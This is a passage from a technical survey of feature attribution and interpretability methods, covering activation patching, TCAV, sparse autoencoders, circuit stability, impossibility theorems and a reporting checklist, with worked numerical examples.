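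*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing how one corrupts the second prompt, or which output one measures, can lead to different interpretations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), activation patching made it easier to get good scores, but mean ablation gave more complete circuits, so a good score can reflect an easy test. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the replacement to fit the question. For example, a user can replace activations with zeros if the circuit should include what makes the model output a name at all, or with means to study only how the model picks the name.

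### Concept vectors

TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, scores a concept such as "striped" instead of a component. The user defines the concept with a set of example images. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, describe the calculation, which for a label such as "zebra" works as follows:

1. Run the model on the striped images and on random images, and save the activations from one layer.
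2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector v.
3. For each zebra image, compute the sensitivity ∇h(a) · v, where h is the model's output for "zebra" as a function of the layer's activations a.
4. Report the share of zebra images with a positive sensitivity. This is the TCAV score.

A score of 0.9 means that moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the output for 90% of the zebra images. Even a meaningless direction gets some score, so the user trains many concept vectors on different selections of images, trains others on random images alone, and compares the two groups of scores with a t-test. The user treats the concept as relevant only if its scores differ significantly from those of the random vectors.

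A concept can still pass the test when the model doesn't use it. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to recognise whether a red or green bar was horizontal or vertical. Colour was unrelated to the answer. The network classified every test image correctly, yet colour was significant under TCAV in two of the network's three layers. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but TCAV counts only their signs. A sensitivity of 0.001 on every image gives a score of 1, just as a sensitivity of 10 would.

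Schrouff and colleagues fix this by adding a baseline a′. Their method applies Integrated Gradients from a′ to the layer's activations a, and keeps the part along the concept vector v. With a′ = a − λv, which removes an amount λ of the concept, the score equals h(a) − h(a′), the resulting drop in output. On the bars, with a black image as the baseline, the colour scores were no longer significant. The user now has to choose a baseline, and the scores don't satisfy completeness.

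### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

TCAV can test only the concepts that a user thinks of. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a weighted sum of many learned directions, constrained so that only a few have nonzero weights for any input. Researchers call these directions features, although they are not parts of the input. A user can patch these directions or estimate their effects with gradients, as with any other component.

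The main limit is that people can check only a small fraction of an autoencoder's directions. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) reports that an autoencoder typically has 16,384 to 262,144 directions, and that earlier studies inspected around a hundred by hand, less than 1% of even the smaller number. Language models write and grade descriptions of the rest, with no correct descriptions to compare them with. Some directions respond to inputs with nothing in common, and sometimes two directions split one concept arbitrarily. A high score for a direction labelled "mathematics" may therefore cover only some mathematical terms. The autoencoder's sum also doesn't reproduce the layer's activations exactly, and no direction accounts for the remainder.

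Attribution graphs link such directions into a diagram for a single prompt, with a number on each link showing how much one direction contributes to the next. Researchers at Anthropic introduced them in 2025. Their method holds the attention weights fixed, so the graph can't show why a head attended to a particular word. They reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

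### How much do circuits vary?

The methods differ in what they require and in whether they give any measure of uncertainty:

| Method | Passes | Comparison value | Other samples | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One forward pass per component, plus one to save the activations | Second prompt | The matched prompt | None by default |
| Attribution patching | Two forward, one backward | Second prompt | The matched prompt | Optional check for missed effects |
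| LTP | One forward, one backward | Zero, built in | None | None |
| TCAV | One forward and one backward per image, plus training the classifiers | None | Concept examples and random images | Test against random vectors |

Circuits rarely come with an uncertainty estimate, although they depend on the data and the settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this dependence in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used attribution patching for connections and EAP-IG, a version that averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits share by the number in at least one of them.

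Redrawing the dataset 100 times from the same samples, with replacement, gave an average overlap of 0.56. New datasets from the same source gave 0.79, and reworded prompts gave 0.80. Approximation is only part of the cause, because even the exact effect of a connection varied between samples, with a standard deviation of about half the average effect. When attribution patching was used to approximate the effect, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

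Changing the settings had larger effects. For a task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct must name a later year than the one in the prompt, two variants of EAP-IG returned circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size exaggerates the disagreement, since the overlap would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of the samples, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either. On the indirect-object task, two other variants shared a single connection, but both disagreed with the model on 69% of the samples, so their instability is weak evidence of how stable more accurate circuits would be.

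Better scoring can reduce some of the variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) point out in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that EAP-IG weights every step between the prompts equally, even if most of the activation's change happens in a few of them. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. Suppose x goes from 0 to 1, the activation is x² and the output is the square of the activation. The output rises by 1. With many steps, CEAP's score is also 1, while EAP-IG's is 0.67. On four models, circuits found from different selections of 1,000 samples overlapped about as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, or more.

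Changes in a prompt's wording are harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues found circuits for individual sentences in a task where GPT-2 must match a verb to its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Méloux and colleagues found much more agreement between circuits for reworded prompts, perhaps because they averaged scores over whole datasets before selecting a circuit. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because nobody can test every possible wording.

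They are less worried about circuits that seem to fail badly on single samples, because the usual measure divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect and can exaggerate small differences. If switching between the two prompts changes the full model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the ratio is 21 instead of the ideal 1, although the two changes differ by only 0.20.

However, different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a task that requires copying a word piece from earlier in the prompt. The groups of samples differed only in how common the word pieces were in the training data. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on one another's samples. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, the connections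 shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the same procedure was applied to small transformers trained to use two different rules, and it did detect the difference.

This result depends on a strict test that keeps only the selected connections in a circuit. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, which raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and makes almost any circuit look good.

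Makou and colleagues kept the form of the prompt fixed, while Wu and colleagues changed the sentence template, which could require a different computation. Wu and colleagues report one case in which patching a circuit taken from another sentence and meant to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular verbs instead. Running each template's circuit on the other templates' sentences, as Makou and colleagues did for rare and common word pieces, would show how often such reversals happen.

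## Why does no single method support every operation?

No method described so far performs all five operations in its standard form. In the table below, "built in" means that the method's standard version performs the operation. "Add" means that users can get the operation through extra runs or a published extension, as named in the cell. "No" means that the method cannot support it. "Rerun" means removing one feature and recording how much another feature's score changes, which gives a joint score for the pair.

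| Method | Access needed | Passes for one output | Baseline | Joint scoring | Relations between samples | Uncertainty | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | No | Add: second derivatives | No | Add: retraining | Saturation and noise |
| LRP | Network internals | 1 forward, 1 backward | No | Add: rerun | No | Add: retraining | Needs a rule for every layer type |
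| Grad-CAM | Network internals | 1 forward, 1 backward | No | Add: rerun | No | Add: retraining | One score for a large block of pixels |
| DeepLIFT | Network internals | 2 forward, 1 backward | Built in | Add: rerun | No | Add: retraining | Software covers only some layer types |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | About 50 of each | No | Add: second derivatives | No | Add: spread of the draws | Measures only local sensitivity |
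| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 of each | Built in | Add: Integrated Hessians | No | Add: retraining | Scores depend on the baseline |
| Expected gradients | Gradients | Hundreds of each | Built in | Add: second derivatives | No | Add: spread of the draws | Needs many draws |
| Occlusion | Outputs | 1 per feature, plus 1 | Built in | Add: hide pairs | No | Add: retraining | Misses features that can replace each other |
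| LIME | Outputs | 1,000 to 5,000 | Built in | Add: terms for pairs | No | Add: BayesLIME | The linear fit can be poor |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs | Thousands per background sample | Built in | Add: KernelSHAP-IQ | No | Add: spread of the draws | Runs the model on impossible inputs |
| TreeSHAP | The trees | None | Built in | Add: tree interactions | No | Add: retraining | Works only on trees |
| SPEX | Outputs | About 38,000 for 1,000 features | Built in | Built in | No | Add: new draws | Needs most interactions to be tiny |
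| Permutation importance | Outputs and a dataset | 1 per feature and shuffle | Built in | Add: shuffle groups | Built in | Add: more shuffles | Describes a dataset, not one output |
| TRAK | Gradients and training data | 1 of each per training sample and model | No | No | Built in | Add: spread between models | Scores training samples, not features |

For any method, retraining the model can show how much its results vary between training runs, so the uncertainty column lists retraining only where no quicker option is available. The table also leaves out clustering, which works on any method's scores.

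Captum's comparison matrix covers passes and baselines but not relations between samples or uncertainty. One of its 19 entries, NoiseTunnel, is an example of how software can add an operation to an existing method. It runs any other method in the library repeatedly with noise added to the input, then returns the average or variance of the scores. For gradients, that variance is VarGrad, which doesn't fill the gap for uncertainty.

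The matrix also shows that the number of passes depends on the software. For exact Shapley values, it lists one pass per feature for every possible order of the features, or about 36 million passes for ten features. But ten features form only 1,024 different sets, so a program that stores each result needs 1,024 passes.

### Access to the model

Methods that use only outputs work on almost any model, but they give up the backward pass, which covers every feature at once.

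Gradient methods don't work for every model, even with full access to the model. A decision tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. TreeSHAP relies on the structure of the trees for its speed, and LRP computes its scores through the layers of a network, so neither transfers to the other's type of model. Training data attribution needs the training data, which developers often keep private even when they publish a model's weights.

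One way around these limits is to train a second model to imitate the original, using a type of model that has the right structure. ProxySPEX does this with decision trees. The scores then describe the second model rather than the original.

### The cost of combining operations

Combining operations multiplies the computation they require. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes per input. Repeating it for 20 baselines takes 1,000 of each, and doing that for 25 retrained models takes 25,000 of each.

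Joint scores raise the total much further. Integrated Hessians averages over two path variables, so 50 steps for each require 2,500 points, and at each point the software differentiates the gradient once per feature. For a loan table with 20 features, 20 baselines and 25 models, that makes 25 million differentiations, which would take almost three days at 100 per second.

Retraining can take more computation than all the attributions. Training a network for ten rounds on 50,000 samples takes 500,000 forward and backward passes, so training 25 networks takes 12.5 million. The bank can reuse the networks for every applicant, but it must process 500 applications before the attributions have taken as much computation as the training.

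Drawing baselines and path points at random, as expected gradients does, avoids some of the multiplication. Suppose single draws vary around a model's own score with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the scores of retrained models vary with a standard deviation of 0.12. With 25 models, the standard error of the average score is

√(0.12² / 25 + 0.5² / total number of draws)

| Draws per model | Total draws | Standard error |
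|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 0.024 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.055 |

Cutting the draws from 25,000 to 1,000 barely matters here, because most of the remaining error comes from having only 25 models. With so few draws per model, however, the scores for any one model no longer add up exactly to the change in output, so the user can't tell from a mismatch whether the software has a fault.

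### Disagreement between methods

Two methods can measure different things, and more compute doesn't change that. For f = min(x₁, 1) + 0.4x₂ at the input (2, 1), the plain gradient is 0 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂, because small changes to x₁ don't affect f when x₁ is above 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives 1 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂, so the two methods rank the features in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct.

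Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues measured how much attribution methods differ and called these differences the disagreement problem. Sarpong and Commey report that the study covered six methods and four tasks, and that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju say in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) that practitioners who face such conflicts rely on rules of thumb such as personal preference.

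Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share a value function, baseline, path and way of altering inputs. Even two versions of SHAP can fail this condition, if one uses the marginal rule and the other the conditional rule. Before reporting a disagreement, they recommend these checks:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
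2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget.

Only a difference that survives all three counts as a substantive disagreement.

The principle behind these checks is slightly too strong, though the checks themselves are sensible. In a linear model with a baseline of zeros, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give the same scores. If they differ, the model must be non-linear somewhere between the baseline and the input. In the example above, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients differ only for x₁, which correctly identifies it as the feature whose effect has levelled off.

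Even if methods measure different things, a benchmark might show which one is best for a given purpose. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, 2024) compared 17 methods on images, 3D scans and point clouds, using 20 metrics of faithfulness to the model, robustness to small changes, and simplicity. They ranked the methods under each metric and tested whether a method's ranks varied less between metrics than random ranks would.

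On images, metrics mostly agreed about KernelSHAP, expected gradients and a version of DeepLIFT that averages over baselines. For occlusion, gradient times input, ordinary DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), they agreed significantly in only about 27% of cases. The test used a 10% significance level, so random ranks would pass about 10% of the time. A study that uses one or two metrics can easily favour one of these methods by accident.

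Expected gradients ranked first overall, but it isn't necessarily the right choice for every user, because the ranking depends on how much weight each criterion gets and some of the metrics are questionable. The simplicity metrics, for example, treat every pixel separately. Grad-CAM's smooth maps scored as more complex than scattered dots on these metrics, although Klein and colleagues considered the smooth maps more localised and less noisy.

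Newer results on text also vary. In Arras and colleagues' verb test, the best method depended on the model. XAI-Units showed that even tests with known answers can depend on a convention.

### Sensitivity and completeness

Some of these conflicts are unavoidable. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that a list of feature scores can't, in general, have both of two properties that many users expect. Their theorem covers piecewise-linear models, such as ReLU networks, which compute a linear function w₁x₁ + … + w_D x_D + b in each region of the input space.

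- Under **weak dependence**, the scores depend only on the region's weights and constant. They stay the same as the input moves within the region.
- Under **completeness** in their broad sense, anyone who knows the scores and the input can work out the output. A second version uses a baseline and asks only for the difference between the two outputs.

The proof is a counting argument. The linear function in each region has D weights and one constant, but an attribution has only D scores, so two different functions must share the same scores. For example, 2x + 1 and 2x + 5 both have a gradient of 2, so someone who sees only that score and the input can't tell which of the two outputs is right. The argument requires scores that change continuously with the weights, because otherwise a single real number could encode two others by alternating their digits, though no ordinary attribution method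 does this.

Srinivas and Fleuret show the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. The baseline is zero.

| Input | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3, 1 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3, 1 | 10, 6 |

All three inputs lie in the same region, where the output is more sensitive to x₁, yet Integrated Gradients ranks the features differently for each one, which Srinivas and Fleuret call counter-intuitive. The rankings differ because the scores correctly add up the changes in the output along the whole path from zero, and x₂ mattered more on the first part of that path. Users need the gradient to find the effect of a small change, and Integrated Gradients to divide the whole output among the features.

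The theorem has a few exceptions. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the gradient has both properties, because the output equals the sum of each feature times its gradient. The conflict also disappears when the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region.

Another way out is to return more than D numbers. Srinivas and Fleuret's full-gradient method also scores the network's constants, or biases:

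f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ

For f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, the feature gets a score of 0 and the first constant gets 1. The scores add up to the output and need no baseline, but a score for a constant is little help to someone who asked about features. A large network also has too many biases to inspect one by one. For convolutional networks, Srinivas and Fleuret combine all the scores into a single picture, called FullGrad. The picture is only an approximation, since it again has one score per pixel and the theorem applies to it.

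### Fitting a model in every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues reached a different limit by treating attribution as curve fitting. They showed that eight methods all fit a linear function g to the model f and differ only in where they fit it and how they measure the error:

| Method | Where it fits the linear function | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Extremely close to the input | Gradients |
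| SmoothGrad | At noisy copies of the input | Gradients |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features | At noisy copies of the input | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | On the line from zero, extremely close to the input | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Along the whole line from zero to the input | Gradients |
| Occlusion | With one feature singled out at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | With random sets of features hidden, favouring small changes | Outputs |
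| KernelSHAP | With random sets of features hidden, using Shapley weights | Outputs |

Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit this scheme.

Let d be the worst error of the best linear function over all inputs. The theorem states that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. The result holds for any type of model.

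The saturated function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) illustrates this for inputs from 0 to 2. The best line over the whole range is 0.25 + 0.5x, which is off by up to 0.25, so d = 0.25. The gradient at x = 2 gives the flat line g = 1, which is exact from 1 to 2 but off by 1 at x = 0. The average gradient gives the line 0.5x, which is exact at both ends but off by 0.5 at x = 1.

Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until the user specifies a neighbourhood. The best linear explanation is then the one that minimises the error there. The theorem matters less if the neighbourhood where an explanation fails contains only inputs that the user doesn't care about. It also allows perfect explanations when d is zero, which happens when the model is linear. Han and colleagues use that case as a test, and recommend methods that would recover a linear model exactly.

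### Complete scores and the model's behaviour

A third theorem, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022), concerns what users can infer from the scores of methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, the method can score each function by itself. The theorem also assumes that the possible models are moderately varied, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

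Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attribution scores satisfying completeness and linearity can fail to reveal how the model behaves near the input. Two papers from 2026 describe this result loosely. Sarpong and Commey describe a conflict between linearity, completeness and a criterion like faithfulness. *The Attribution Impossibility* states that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

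Two small ReLU networks with one feature are enough to see why. Both have a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Effect of a small increase at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Rises |
| 2 · max(0, x) − 3 · max(0, x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | Falls |

With one feature, completeness alone determines the score, which is 1 − 0 = 1 for both networks. A user who knows only the score can't tell whether slightly increasing the feature would raise or lower the output.

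Suppose the user answers "rises" with probability p whenever the score is 1. The user is then correct with probability p for the first network (the test's sensitivity) and 1 − p for the second (its specificity). These add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the score and tossed a coin. In the general theorem, specificity is likewise at most 1 − sensitivity. The theorem covers models with many features because linearity lets us treat each feature like the single one here.

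This worst-case result shows only that suitable pairs of models exist. Scores may still be useful for the networks people train. The practical conclusion is to define the question and then test it directly. For example, running the model once more with a slightly higher income shows whether that increase would raise an offer. Questions about a whole range of changes need more runs, about 20,000 in one of the paper's examples. Gradients remain reliable for small enough changes.

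How small a region a local explanation must cover to be informative depends on how sharply the model's function can bend. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for tabular data. The user starts with all the functions they consider possible and keeps those that give the observed prediction. The explanation then rules out every function that would have received a different explanation. It is informative if, on a random sample of inputs, there is a nonzero chance that the remaining functions can produce fewer combinations of labels than were possible before the explanation.

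By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can have the observed value and gradient at one point and then bend in any direction right next to it. SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, since a deep enough tree can change its outputs in tiny regions without changing the averages that SHAP uses. In both cases, any finite number of explanations is still uninformative.

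The same explanations become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough. Suppose a function of one feature has an output of 1 and a gradient of 2 at the current input, and its second derivative never exceeds 1 in size. If the feature rises by 0.5, the output must lie between 1.875 and 2.125. For trees, a limit on the depth is enough to make SHAP informative. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest supplying explanations together with information about the model's robustness. That information is easy to supply for a tree whose depth is known, but useful limits on the curvature of a large network are much harder to prove.

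*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can't represent even some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups can. This is compatible with the result from Günther and colleagues because they require only that an explanation rule something out, whereas *Sum-of-Parts* requires the scores to reproduce the function.

### Stable rankings of correlated features

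The previous theorems concern one trained model. *The Attribution Impossibility* compares models from different training runs, and defines three properties that a ranking of features might have:

- It is faithful if the feature with the higher score in a model always ranks higher.
- It is stable if it is the same for every training run.
- It is total if it puts every pair of features in order. The paper calls this "complete", but it has nothing to do with scores adding up.

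The theorem assumes that for two correlated features, such as income and savings, income scores higher in some training run and savings scores higher in another. A total ranking must put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking must then also put income first in the run where savings scores higher, so it isn't faithful. The same argument applies if savings comes first.

The proof has been checked in Lean, a computer language for verifying proofs, but its practical importance depends on how often the assumption holds. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. The survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at its 10% threshold, so the true share is probably higher. Gan and colleagues' low stability scores also suggest that instability is common. The assumption fails if training always produces the same model or if the algorithm has a built-in preference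 between the features. Switching to conditional SHAP doesn't help when both features have equal causal effects.

Users can keep any two of the properties. Someone who explains a single deployed model gives up stability. Someone who wants a ranking that stays stable under retraining can use DASH, which averages absolute SHAP scores over several trained models, usually 25. If two features are interchangeable, their averages approach the same value and DASH should report a tie, so the user gains stability but gives up an order between those features. The averages also describe a way of training rather than a particular model, such as the one a bank uses.

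*The Attribution Impossibility* tested this on artificial data by measuring how often pairs of correlated features swapped ranks. CI SHAP, one of the alternatives, ranks a pair only if the two features' confidence intervals don't overlap.

| Method | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| One model, resampled SHAP scores | 16.2% | 16.1% | 18.8% |
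| DASH with 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| CI SHAP | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Resampling the SHAP scores of one model doesn't help, because the instability comes from training. CI SHAP had the lowest rates but ranked only about 55% of the pairs. DASH's success shows that these features weren't interchangeable. If they had been, any method that ranked every pair would have swapped them half the time, however many models it averaged. Averaging helps here because it reveals real differences that a single training run can hide.

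The number of models needed depends on the size of that difference. Let Δ be the average gap between two features' scores and σ the standard deviation of the gap between training runs. To get the order right 95% of the time, a user needs about

M = 2.71 · (σ/Δ)²

models. If the gap varies by twice its average size, 11 models are enough. For the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, Δ/σ was about 0.15, so the formula gives 120.

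In the reported test for that pair, the order changed 29.8% of the time with 25 models and never with 50, although the formula implies that an average over 50 models should still be wrong about 14% of the time. The validation used only 50 models in total, so if every group of 50 contained all of them, the groups were identical and the order couldn't change.

An adaptive version of DASH saves some training by starting with five models and training more only if some pairs remain unclear. In a survey of 37 datasets, 40% needed five models, 35% needed ten and 25% needed the full 25, an average of about 12. Stopping early can increase the number of false results, and *The Attribution Impossibility* presents this version as a practical rule without a formal guarantee.

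### A reporting checklist

Since no method can avoid all these choices, Sarpong and Commey propose that studies report them using a ten-item checklist. The last column comes from their example, in which a researcher applies Integrated Gradients to an image classifier.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and explained output | ResNet-50, score for the predicted label before the softmax |
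| 2 | Features, grouping and any processing of the scores for display | Single pixels |
| 3 | Baseline or background data | The image, heavily blurred |
| 4 | Value function or way of altering inputs | A single baseline |
| 5 | Path, or how the method draws sets of features | Straight line, 200 steps |
| 6 | Mathematical properties that hold or fail | Completeness, linearity and symmetry hold |
| 7 | Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | Less than 1% from the result with 2,000 steps |
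| 8 | Result of a randomisation test | Passes when the weights are randomised layer by layer |
| 9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Insertion score 0.74, largest change after small input changes 0.18 |
| 10 | Known failures that could apply | Saturation, and unnatural images along the path |

Filling in the list takes only a paragraph and would settle many apparent disagreements without rerunning experiments. Some items suit neural networks better than other models. In their other example, Sarpong and Commey apply TreeSHAP to a credit model made of boosted trees and report a test with random weights, but trees don't have weights in the way neural networks do. Training the trees on shuffled labels would be a clearer test.

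The list also has no item for retraining variation. In the credit illustration, the entry for item 7 is that TreeSHAP is exact and has no sampling error. Yet two of the model's features, income and debt-to-income ratio, have a correlation of 0.71, and *The Attribution Impossibility* uses the same two features as its example of a pair that can swap places between training runs. A study could therefore complete all ten items and still report a ranking that retraining would change. An eleventh item could be the number of times the researchers retrained the model and how often the top features kept their order.
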